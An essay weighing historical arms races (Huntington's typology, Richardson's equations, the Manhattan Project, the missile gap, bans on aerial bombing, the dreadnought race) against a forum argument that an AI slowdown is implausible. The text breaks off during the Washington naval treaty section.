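# Does technology win arms races? Weapons fielded, restrained and abandoned, and what they imply for machine learning

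## What the claim says and what would test it

In an arms race, rivals increase or improve their weapons in response to one another. Britain and Germany competed this way in battleships before 1914, as did the United States and the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons after 1945. People who doubt that anyone can slow the development of artificial intelligence often argue from this history. They say that rivals built whatever gave them an edge, regardless of what anyone else wanted, and that the weapons remained.

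In late 2023, two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, argued the point beneath *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, an essay from the blog The Roots of Progress published just after the boardroom fight at OpenAI. One thought a worldwide pause on AI plausible, though not especially likely, and reasoned that people were mostly aware of the danger, that governments saw AI as more likely to destabilise than to stabilise, and that great powers will interfere in other countries when their security is at stake. This commenter expected a pause to resemble the licensing of nuclear plants, where building is legal with approval, but approval takes decades.

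The sceptic answered with what he called the "dumbest possible frequentist algorithm", which meant counting how often each outcome had happened before. He could think of perhaps one case in which humanity had declined to build a useful weapon out of concern for its long-term effects, biological weapons. He doubted even that one, since a contagious germ would hit everyone, including its owners. Against it he listed every major category of weapon he could think of, including bronze, iron, horse archers, castles, muskets, submarines, stealth aircraft and tanks. He stopped at what he counted as 21 because he was bored, though the list has 20 entries. He then offered 5% as a generous estimate of the chance of a multilateral AI slowdown. He thought AI should be harder to give up than a tank because it also helps with medicine, housing and catching criminals.

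It is a separate question whether such a count can support any probability. The other commenter more or less accepted the 5% anyway, because the alternative looked so bad. As the sceptic summarised that view, humanity survives in half of the futures with a slowdown and in 2% of the futures with a race. A 5% chance of a slowdown then contributes 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while a 95% chance of a race contributes only 1.9.

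The two also disagreed over cases. The advocate of a pause cited Iran, which the United States and Israel had forbidden to acquire nuclear weapons, a ban that seemed at the time to be holding. The sceptic replied that Iran is not a superpower, and that a superpower would train its own experts and build its own chip plants. He had a point, because Iran is a case of enforced denial, in which stronger states keep a weapon from a weaker one. It is good evidence that wanting a weapon and having a rival are not always enough to get it, but poor evidence that strong states will restrain themselves, as an AI slowdown among the leading powers would require.

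The sceptic had asked, mockingly, whether Britain's rivals could have stopped its warships by getting the Pope to declare grapeshot un-Christian. The other commenter replied that Pope Innocent II had tried something similar with crossbows and that nobody had effectively enforced it. The relevant text is canon 29 of a church council held in 1139. In the translation on Medieval Sourcebook's *The Canons of the Second Lateran Council*, it forbids slingers and archers, on pain of anathema (expulsion from the Church), to practise their "deadly and God-detested art" against Christians. This translation does not mention crossbows, but others have "crossbowmen" where it has "slingers". The translator, H. J. Schroeder, suspected that the council was condemning a sort of tournament in which men shot for wagers. *The Medieval Crossbow as Surgical Instrument* (2012) takes the more familiar view that the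 council and several later popes were horrified by the crossbow's efficiency and banned it from wars between Christians. It also calls the ban ineffective, "like so many attempts at arms control". Richard the Lionheart later made the crossbow popular in England and was killed by one.

Both commenters could cite the crossbow ban as evidence. The sceptic could point out that the highest authority in Latin Christendom forbade a useful weapon and soldiers kept using it. The advocate of a pause could answer that the ban was not enforced, and that Iran shows the difference enforcement makes. To learn more from the crossbow, or from the 20 other weapons, we have to state exactly what history is supposed to have shown.

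### Three claims, and a fourth to set aside

The sceptic's argument contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that rivalry forces a weapon into use. A state that would be content without the weapon builds it because a rival has it or may have it soon. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described this as a tendency in *Arms Races* (1958), writing that in an arms race "what is technically possible tends to become politically necessary." "Use" should be read here as fielding at scale, which rivalry could plausibly force. Fielding at scale means producing a weapon in quantity and issuing it to forces, whether or not they ever fire it.

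Another claim is that when governments or churches try to hold a weapon back, they fail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which argues for arms control (agreements between states to limit the development, number, deployment or use of weapons), reports that some people still consider it futile. The historical record looks more mixed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts to ban or regulate weapons and found successes as well as failures. They attribute the difference partly to a weapon's military value relative to its perceived horribleness, and partly to whether political and social conditions make control feasible.

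The remaining claim is that once somebody has built the weapon, the world is stuck with it. Although the sceptic's list is decent evidence that people build weapons that work, it is rather bad evidence that they keep them. He included the phalanx, the horse archer and the castle because armies adopted them, but no modern army relies on any of the three.

The claim about rivalry requires only that both sides end up with the new weapon. The phrase "technology wins arms races" can also suggest that the better-armed side wins the war, but many races never lead to one. By Huntington's account, a race may end in fighting, in an agreement, or in one side holding its lead until the other gives up. France launched an ironclad warship in November 1859, thirteen months before Britain did, and by May 1861 had fifteen built or building against Britain's seven. For a few years France equaled or surpassed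 Britain at sea in the type of ship that mattered most. The two countries did not fight, and by 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen. Superior technology won France neither a war nor the race, but the case still fits the claim because both navies adopted ironclads.

### What counts as an arms race

Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive increase in armaments, in peacetime, by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Each side must be responding to the other. A country can arm for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as helping an industry or reducing unemployment. Huntington's example is the United States Navy, which apparently grew in the 1880s and 1890s without responding to any other country. He thought true arms races were rare before 1789. Warships changed little in their fundamentals between 1650 and 1850, so a state had little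 chance of out-inventing its neighbour, and states under the old social order could not mobilise enough men and money to outbuild a neighbour for long.

If he is right, the first eight entries on the sceptic's list (bronze, iron, spear-throwers, phalanxes, horse archers, cannon, muskets and castles) mostly come from a time without arms races in this sense. They show that soldiers adopt what works. The claim about rivalry is stronger, because it implies that states would have held back if the other side had.

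Huntington mainly distinguishes between races in numbers and races in quality. In a race in numbers, each side multiplies the forces it already has, and governments must decide how much to add. Germany and France expanded their armies this way after 1871. Germany added 25,000 men by a law of 1880, citing reforms in neighbouring countries. France expanded conscription in 1889, and Germany added another 20,000 men the next year. In a race in quality, each side replaces its weapons with better ones, and governments must decide how soon to do so. France and Britain raced this way when they went from sail to steam and from wood to iron.

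Huntington compared a race in numbers to a marathon, in which whoever falls well behind stays behind, and a race in quality to a series of sprints, each with a new starting line, so that no lead lasts. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. Races in quality can also cost less than one would expect, because spending on the new weapon replaces spending on the old. British naval expenditure fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, as ironclads replaced wooden battleships. Huntington concluded that races in numbers were more likely to end in war, because they place ever greater burdens on the whole population.

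When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors added a table of outcomes for the thirteen races on his list. Of the twelve that had finished by then, five ended in war, three ended in arms control, and four petered out. These are judgement calls on a small sample. For example, the table lists the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, but Britain and Germany were at war two years later.

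Discussions of AI often use "arms race" in a different sense. LessWrong's entry describes an AI arms race as several parties trying to be first to develop machine intelligence, so the race ends when one of them succeeds. As in Huntington's race in quality, the key question is "How soon?" But Huntington thought that a lead in quality always disappears, while the concern in the LessWrong entry is that the winner ends up in control of everything. Evidence from weapons races applies more easily to AI if leads in AI also disappear.

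### The stages of a weapon's life

A weapon is conceived, funded, developed, mass-produced, fielded, perhaps used, and eventually retired, and people can intervene at any of these stages. Restraint is a decision not to develop, build, field or use a weapon that was available or within reach, and these are four quite different decisions. Treaties also treat these decisions separately. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that an agreement may forbid production, deployment or use, and may limit either quantity or quality.

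The canon of 1139 banned only the use of crossbows against Christians, and the popes allowed their use against enemies outside Christendom. A lord could still commission crossbows, store them and train men to shoot them. The means to violate the ban therefore stayed close at hand, which may be part of why it failed. But a limit on use alone can hold. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe made and stored poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield.

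The stage at which restraint happens matters for the LessWrong argument because a pause on AI would have to act early, on research and building. An army that stockpiles a weapon and then chooses not to fire it has shown restraint, but too late for anyone who wanted the weapon never to exist. The pause advocate's best example of early restraint was conditional. According to this commenter, the Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they set a level of risk above which they would have abandoned the bomb and accepted the chance of a Nazi victory. The estimated risk was below that level, so their commitment was never tested.

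### What would count against each claim

The claim is that rivalry forces weapons into use. Evidence against it would be a state that had a live rival, could have built a weapon, believed the weapon would be militarily useful, and still did not field it. The third condition is difficult because one can always say afterwards that an abandoned weapon must have been useless, which is close to what the sceptic did with contagious germs. If giving up a weapon proves that it was not worth having, no case can count against the claim. Usefulness must therefore be judged by what soldiers and officials thought at the time, as shown in their plans, tests and budgets. The claim would also fail if a state fielded a weapon but its records showed that it would have done so without any rival.

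"Restraint fails" can mean that it always fails or that it usually does. One good counterexample would disprove "always", but testing "usually" requires some idea of how often people have tried. A good counterexample is a limit that held for years while the weapon remained useful, the parties could still have made it, and they still had reason to fear each other. A signed agreement is not enough, because a limit on only what a state was not going to build is not evidence of whether restraint works. Huntington thought most disarmament proposals were moves in the race. He gave the example of Britain, which kept proposing naval limits to Germany between 1905 and 1912, while Britain was ahead. He also cited the United States, which could easily agree in 1936 to a six-year pause in building large cruisers because it already had under way all those that an earlier treaty allowed it.

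Argentina and Chile come closer to a counterexample. They had been arming against each other since 1892, both were running out of money, and in 1901 Chile's president said that the country must either use its armaments or reduce them. In 1902 they agreed to limit their navies and to send their remaining border disputes to arbitration. But the same settlement also dealt with the quarrel behind the arms race, so it is hard to say how well the naval limits would have worked on their own.

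A limit can look more effective than it is for two reasons. A party may cheat in secret, in which case restraint has failed even if nobody notices for decades. Or the parties may keep to the limit but shift their effort to a weapon it does not cover. Such substitution means that restraint can succeed for the limited weapon without slowing the race.

Whether weapons persist depends on what one measures. Knowledge of how to make a weapon hardly ever disappears, so if the claim means only that, it is true but not very interesting. Stocks, production capacity and use can all disappear, though not necessarily together. The reason a weapon disappeared also matters. France laid down its last wooden battleships before 1856, while the British Admiralty was still asking for a record purchase of timber in 1861. Within a few years both navies had turned to iron. The wooden battleship disappeared only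 because a deadlier ship replaced it, so its disappearance gives no reason to hope that AI will be withdrawn. Strong evidence against the claim would be a weapon whose owners destroyed their stocks and closed the factories with nothing better to replace it, while their rivals could still have made it.

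## How rivalry pushes states to build and field a weapon

Two states can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. One state, unsure of its neighbour, buys artillery to protect itself. The neighbour can count the guns but can't tell whether they are meant for defence, because most guns that can defend a border can also help an army cross one. So the neighbour buys guns too, and both states have spent money and become less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. John Herz described it in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978.

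A security dilemma can occur even when neither state plans to attack. It arises because there is no authority over states to punish an attack or enforce a promise, so each has to judge the other largely by its weapons. Both would be better off if neither armed, so an agreement is possible if each can check on the other. If one state does intend to invade, its neighbour faces no dilemma and is right to arm. But a government often cannot tell which situation it is in.

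### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, turned this kind of mutual reaction into a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is one state's level of armament and y is its rival's, while dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first state reacts to each unit of the rival's arms, and l measures how strongly the rival reacts to the first state's. The coefficients a and b measure how much the expense and fatigue of existing arms slow further arming. The terms g and h represent grievances, ambitions and any other reasons to arm that do not depend on what the rival has.

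Take two identical states with a = b = 2 and g = h = 3. Since they are identical, x equals y, and each stops arming when kx − 2x + 3 = 0, which gives x = 3/(2 − k). If neither reacted to the other at all, each would settle at 1.5. With k = l = 1, each settles at 3, so mutual reaction has doubled the arms on both sides. With k = l = 1.9, each settles at 30. At k = l = 2 the reaction cancels the drag completely, and the grievance adds three units a year forever. Above 2 there is no ceiling either, and growth accelerates. (For states that are not identical, the race has a ceiling if k times l is less than a times b.)

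The table shows what happens if both sides start with nothing and we measure time in years.

| Reaction (k = l) | Arms after 1 year | Arms after 10 years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 19.0 | 30 |
| 2.1 | 3.2 | 51.5 | no ceiling |

After one year, a race that will level off at 30 looks almost the same as a race that will never level off. Small changes also have large effects near the threshold. If k and l stay at 1.9 but arms become somewhat more burdensome, so that a and b rise from 2 to 2.5, each side settles at 5 instead of 30. A modest tax on arming, or a modest fall in suspicion, could reduce arms greatly in a race near the threshold but very little in a mild one.

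The equations also define precisely how much a state would have armed without a rival. In the example, 1.5 units are due to the state's own reasons, and the rest is due to the rival. This is much harder to work out for real countries, because their budgets show only the total.

Richardson's model treats armament as a single quantity, so it describes a race in numbers better than a race in quality, and it cannot explain why a navy would replace one kind of ship with another. Its constants never change, so it cannot account for negotiations, elections or inventions. Richardson said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations also assume that each state knows what arms the other has, which matters a good deal in the two American cases below.

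### Competition as selection

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that military and economic competition limits which technologies and institutions a society can keep. He calls this military-economic adaptationism, and it applies to new kinds of weapon as well.

The argument starts from variation in how groups respond to a new technology. Some ignore it, some use it for ceremony or amusement, and some find a use that makes them richer or stronger. Groups in the last category gain on their competitors in war or trade. Those competitors must then adopt the technology too, or lose their land, people and markets to the groups that did. Historians who reject the idea that technology determines history often say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe replied, in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation,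 that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

Dafoe's opponents, the social constructivists, study how particular technologies came about. They find people with competing visions and many dead ends, and they conclude that even the bicycle could have turned out differently. Dafoe thinks they are mostly right about the cases they study, but that their methods are poorly suited to trends spanning many societies and centuries. His argument holds best at large scale and over long periods, because selection works only when somebody loses, and a state can go for decades without facing a war it would lose because of its choice. It may also survive with an inferior weapon because it has mountains, money or a strong ally.

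The condition about scale makes the theory more plausible but less useful to the LessWrong sceptic. Even if every surviving great power eventually adopts a decisive weapon, it doesn't follow that any particular power must adopt it within the next ten years, and a ten-year delay is often what people who want to slow AI are asking for.

The pressure also depends on at least one group taking up the technology, since otherwise nobody falls behind by refusing it. Restraint by all the capable states would therefore remove the pressure, but restraint by most of them might achieve little. This is one reason being able to detect a single defector matters so much in arms control.

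### Does competition speed up adoption?

Milner and Solstad tested a milder version of this idea in *Technological Change and the International System*. They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They argue that new technology usually hurts some people at home, who lobby against it. A government can give in to them when it feels safe, but it has more reason to override them when it fears a foreign challenge.

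One study used more than 90,000 yearly observations of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. It calculated how fast each country's use per head was growing, and dropped a technology once its leading user had begun to abandon it. The main test measured rivalry indirectly, by how far a few states dominated the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. Its premise was that states compete harder when power is less concentrated, and the study showed that such periods had more wars, more military disputes and higher military spending.

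States adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation went with a rise in the annual growth of technology use from 4.26% to about 5.6%. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The relationship became about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which do little to help a state resist invasion, as we would expect if fear of other states is part of the cause.

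Sweden's railways show how this might work. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years. A count with royal permission had failed to raise private money, landowners feared what industry would do to their political position, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out, and parliament soon agreed to pay. Johan August Gripenstedt, the future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Swedes had known for years that railways could move troops, so the danger had changed, not the technology. A colonel in the navy's engineering corps led the planning of the main lines, and by the early 1870s railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

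This is good evidence that foreign threats can overcome resistance at home. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the 20 technologies are things like trucks and telephones, and the study measures how fast countries adopted them, not whether they could have refused. The measures of cause and effect also overlap somewhat, because a country that uses more technology makes more steel and burns more fuel. Milner and Solstad repeated the test without steel and energy and found slightly larger effects, which makes the overlap less of a concern. They accept that their timing tests cannot establish causation.

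A larger problem is that concentration doesn't measure rivalry between two particular states. By this measure the Cold War was a time of high concentration, and therefore of weak competition, although it contained the most dangerous arms race in history. Milner and Solstad cite research suggesting that the two superpowers cooperated to stop nuclear technology from spreading. They also included a more direct measure of threat, the growth of military spending by a country's neighbours and by great powers. It went with only slightly faster adoption. They estimate that a doubling of that spending would add at most about a tenth of a percentage point a year. The measure is rough, so I would not read this as proof that particular rivals hardly matter, but the impressive result is about competition in the world as a whole.

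### Military technology before industry

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to study military technology in 35 regions of the world across almost 10,000 years, ending with the Industrial Revolution. For each of 373 societies, they recorded which of 46 military technologies it had, such as particular metals, armour, projectiles, pack animals and fortifications. They combined these records into a score and looked for conditions in one century that predicted the score in the next.

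A region's existing military technology was the best predictor of its later military technology. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and the arrival of iron and cavalry also mattered. Societies that spoke related languages tended to have similar levels of technology, and farm yields had a weaker and less reliable effect. The size of a society and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference. Arabia, for example, had only small-scale societies in the early first millennium, but it adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as trade tied it more closely to the Persian and Roman empires.

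This fits Dafoe's view that the surrounding system matters more than the individual society, but it does not establish that rivalry was the reason. Turchin and colleagues suggest that iron and cavalry set off arms races, which is plausible, since farming societies near the steppe had to deal with mounted archers. But they had no direct measure of rivalry and left that to future work. People near the Silk Routes met more enemies, but they also met more smiths and merchants they could learn from. Simple geographical closeness had no significant effect once the other factors were in the model, which weakens an explanation based on fear of neighbours.

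The data also don't distinguish societies that copied a weapon from societies whose conquerors brought it. Dafoe's argument allows for both, but only copying involves a government giving way to pressure. The data are also in 100-year steps, so the entire Anglo-French ironclad race would fall within a single step. The study is therefore compatible with rivalry as the driver, but its results could have been similar if societies had mostly learned from their trading partners.

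### Many states never adopt

Competition pushes states to field useful weapons, but most navies have no aircraft carriers. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains why. As Milner and Solstad summarise it, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. A carrier is expensive to build and of little use without escorts, trained air crews and admirals who will let aviators take the leading role. A state that lacks the money or cannot manage the reorganisation has to find an ally, look for a cheaper defence or live with the disadvantage.

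A state may fail to adopt a new weapon or way of fighting because it lacks the money or because its own armed forces resist, and the second reason is often harder to understand. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, point out that many European states saw Napoleon's mass army win repeatedly but did not copy it, because it threatened the hierarchy within their own armed forces. Similarly, the US Air Force preferred bombers with crews during the Cold War, and it adopted intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which were more likely to survive an attack, only under direct pressure from President Eisenhower.

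These cases limit the claim that rivalry pushes states to build and field weapons, but they give little support to advocates of restraint. A state that cannot afford a carrier has not chosen to go without one. The Air Force could have had missiles but was slow to want them because it was attached to another nuclear weapon. Rivalry seems to push hardest on the few states that can pay for a new weapon and reorganise to use it, and any serious limit would need those same states to agree.

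### Races against a rival who was not running

Twice in twenty years, Americans rushed to build a weapon because they wrongly feared that an enemy was ahead. Belfield tells both stories in *Are you really in a race?*, drawing mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard feared what Hitler would do with a bomb, so in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable effort. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and weapons factories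 needed the workers and materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German side, also could not rule out that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The Americans did not know this and kept going, spending 0.4% of national income on the project in the peak year. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready. In July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned for limits on its use against Japan, recalling that they had meant it as a defence against the Nazis. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Fear of a German bomb can explain why the project began, but not why it continued for three months after Germany's defeat. By then the weapon was nearly finished, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

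The "missile gap" began with better evidence. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, more than a year before the first successful American test, and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November the Gaither Report, written for Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

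The Soviets decided in 1958 against a rapid build-up of ICBMs. An American intelligence estimate in 1961 found that they had four operational ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. A few years earlier, the United States had also overestimated the Soviet bomber force. American estimates put the Soviet long-range fleet in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviets had 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever made 93.

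Belfield suggests that these fears brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the missile build-up by about five years. The second guess is better supported, since the Soviets began their own build-up about five years later. The first depends on whether Congress would have paid for the bomb in peacetime, which nobody can know. Governments also make the opposite mistake and underestimate their rivals. American officials thought the Soviets would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, but with a great deal of help from spies, the Soviets needed only four.

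A small change to Richardson's model shows how a state's false estimate of its rival's arms can lead the rival to build more. Suppose that two states have settled at 3 units each, with k = l = 1, and one of them comes to believe that its rival has 30. It will now build up to 16.5. The rival can see these real weapons and will build up to 9.75 in response, more than tripling its own arms.

Belief in a rival is enough to start a race. The claim the sceptic needs already allows for this, because a state may build a weapon when it thinks a rival may have it soon. In that sense the two cases support the claim, and they make the push look stronger, since it can operate without a real competitor. But they count against the idea that the United States had no choice. Under Dafoe's mechanism, a state suffers when it falls behind a rival, and the United States had no real rival in either case. If Americans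 had ignored the missile gap in 1960, four Soviet missiles could not have disarmed them.

A mistaken belief also differs from a real rival because better intelligence can correct it. The 1961 estimate corrected the belief in a missile gap, but the United States kept adding missiles for years. The Soviet Union was still a rival, and the armed services, factories and plans were already in place.

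## Aircraft and battleships: a ban that failed and a limit on numbers

Between 1899 and 1939, governments repeatedly tried to restrain both aircraft and battleships. For aircraft, they mostly tried to ban dropping bombs, without limiting how many aircraft a state could build, and this failed. They limited the number and size of battleships but not how navies used them, and those limits held for about fourteen years, with some cheating.

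### Keeping bombs out of the air

In December 1898 Russia, which had invited the other powers to a peace conference at The Hague, suggested a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, as lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* notes, though people speculated a good deal about what aircraft might do later.

The delegates first agreed on a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier, an American officer, persuaded them to cut it to five years. He argued that a balloon nobody could steer would drop its bombs on soldiers and bystanders alike, so armies lost nothing by giving it up. A steerable craft, however, might hit a decisive point and shorten a war, and he did not want to renounce that in advance. The five-year limit left governments free to use the weapon later if it became useful.

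The *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* of projectiles from balloons applied only to wars between its parties, and ceased to apply if a non-party joined in. Britain did not sign. Russia and Japan did, and then fought each other for a year and a half without bombing anything from the air. The ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to the list of parties in the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Russia and Japan made peace the next day. They had kept the ban throughout the war, but neither had aircraft useful enough to give it a reason to break the ban.

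By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the French army had airships, Count Zeppelin was flying his in Germany, and the Wright brothers had flown for more than half an hour. The delegates drafted a renewal of the ban to last until the close of a third conference, as the *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1915) sets out. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan refused to sign it. The United States and Britain signed, and Britain deposited its ratification in November 1909, according to the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910).

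Britain, which had rejected the ban in 1899, now supported it, probably because airships could cross the sea that had protected it and its neighbours had better ones. The powers with promising aircraft had accepted the ban in 1899 but now refused to renew it. The renewed ban was to last until a third conference, which never met, so it formally never expired. This hardly mattered, because any large European war would involve states that had not joined it.

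The 1907 conference did agree on a narrower rule, which limited targets rather than the weapon itself. It forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", words the delegates added with aircraft in mind.

On 1 November 1911, during Italy's invasion of Libya, Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti dropped four small grenades from his aeroplane on Ottoman positions near Tripoli. He broke no ban, because the old declaration had expired and Italy had refused the new one. The grenades did little damage, but within three years the major armies all had air services.

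### Aircraft become useful

During the First World War, aircraft production grew from a few hundred fragile machines into an industry. These are the usual figures for aircraft built by the three largest producers, rounded to the nearest hundred, though historians' counts differ somewhat.

| Country | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 200 | 1,900 | 6,100 | 14,700 | 32,000 |
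| France | 500 | 4,500 | 7,500 | 14,900 | 24,700 |
| Germany | 1,300 | 4,500 | 8,200 | 19,700 | 14,100 |

The United States built nearly 14,000, mostly in 1918, and Italy about 12,000. Russia and Austria-Hungary built between 5,000 and 6,000 each.

Most of these aircraft were not bombers. Armies first wanted aircraft to find the enemy and direct artillery, and then wanted fighters to shoot down the other side's observers. Even if every government had obeyed a ban on bombing, armies would still have had those reasons to build aircraft. The factories and trained pilots would still have existed, so any government that later changed its mind about bombing would have had most of what it needed.

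Despite the renewed declaration, a Zeppelin bombed Liège in August 1914, and in September British naval pilots set out to bomb Zeppelin sheds in Germany. Britain had ratified the declaration, but Germany had not, so it did not apply. German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the war. After aeroplanes bombed London in daylight in 1917, the government decided to create an independent air force, the RAF, partly to strike back.

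After Germany was beaten, the RAF shrank from about 290,000 people to about 30,000 in a little over a year. Aircraft technology was better than ever in 1919, but Britain had no obvious enemy to use it against. This supports the claim that rivalry drives countries to field weapons at scale.

### Three more attempts

The naval conference that met in Washington in 1921 limited battleships, which had no civilian use. It considered limiting aircraft too, but gave up. Its experts saw no practical way to limit the number of military aeroplanes while civil aviation was growing, because aircraft were a dual-use technology. A country could turn airliners into bombers and use the same factories and pilots for both.

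The Washington Naval Conference referred the question of how states might use aircraft in war to a commission of jurists from six countries, who met at The Hague and finished a code in February 1923. The code prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians. It also barred pilots from bombing cities away from the fighting on land, and from attacking military targets there if they could not hit them without indiscriminately bombing the civilians nearby. No government adopted the code, which would have ruled out much of what air forces expected to do in the next war.

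The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932 went further. President Hoover proposed abolishing bombers, and France suggested putting the heaviest aircraft under the League of Nations. By then governments were badly frightened of bombing. Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, told the House of Commons that November that "the bomber will always get through."

Fear of bombing made a ban attractive, but it also made each government more careful about what it might lose. Britain's draft treaty of March 1933 would have abolished bombing except "for police purposes in certain outlying regions", which would have let Britain keep bombing rebels in places like Iraq. Civil aircraft were still a problem because they could be converted into bombers. Germany had no legal air force but did have a large airline, and its Junkers 52 airliner later served as a bomber in Spain. Hitler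 took Germany out of the disarmament conference in October 1933, and the conference stopped serious work the next year.

Britain then rearmed against a threat that it greatly overestimated. In 1937 its planners thought that a German air offensive might kill 600,000 people in sixty days, but German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in nearly six years. Bombers were hard to restrict because officials at the time thought they were extremely useful.

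When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked both sides not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that the others did the same, although German aircraft were already bombing Warsaw. In the west, the two sides mostly spared each other's cities for eight months. Germany bombed Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and the next day the British cabinet allowed raids on industry in the Ruhr. In August German crews hit central London, apparently by mistake, and the RAF bombed Berlin in reply. Germany began its main campaign against London in September.

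By February 1942, Britain had ordered its bombers to target mainly the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed around 37,000 people, and American incendiary bombs killed perhaps 100,000 in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro later compared this breakdown of restraint with the wartime record of submarines and poison gas. American factories produced 96,000 aircraft in 1944, far more than any country built in all of the First World War.

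Aircraft are therefore strong evidence that rivalry forces a useful weapon into service, and fairly strong evidence that restraint fails. But no great power had to break the bombing ban of 1899, because it lapsed and the powers that expected to want bombers declined to renew it. The episode is weak evidence of whether states will keep a limit that requires them to give something up, because they gave up nothing while this one lasted.

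### The dreadnought race

Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. Earlier battleships carried a mixture of guns, but Dreadnought had ten heavy ones and steam turbines that made it faster than any rival. It made every older battleship second-rate and so created one of Huntington's new starting lines, even though Britain owned more of the older ships than any other country. Admiral Fisher, who ran the navy, went ahead because the United States and Japan were designing similar ships, so Britain's lead in old ones would not have lasted.

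Germany could now hope to compete. The table shows the number of dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (equally large but faster and less armoured) in each year's programme. It leaves out three ships that British dominions and colonies paid for.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
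| 1912 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 26 |

The Liberal government that took office in Britain in December 1905 trimmed the navy's plans, partly to free money for social reform and partly in the hope that Germany would do the same. Germany instead passed a law in 1908 that raised its building rate to four ships a year. In 1909 British ministers warned that Germany might have 17, and possibly 21, of these ships by the spring of 1912. After a noisy public campaign, the government ordered eight in one year. Germany had nine in service in April 1912. Unlike the Americans in the missile gap, the British had a real rival, but they overestimated how fast it was building.

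Germany kept to its timetable after Britain's eight ships of 1909, then slowed down in 1912 because its army needed money to face France and Russia. Attempts at an agreement failed. Lord Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin in February 1912 and found that Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return for slower building. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Admiralty, proposed that both countries stop building for a year, which would have preserved Britain's comfortable lead, and Germany refused.

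### The Washington Treaty

German crews sank their own fleet at Scapa Flow in 1919, and the naval race continued among the United States, Japan and Britain. Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916. Japan planned a fleet with eight of each, and by 1921 its navy took roughly a third of the national budget. Britain ordered four very large battlecruisers that year, though it was deep in debt to the United States.

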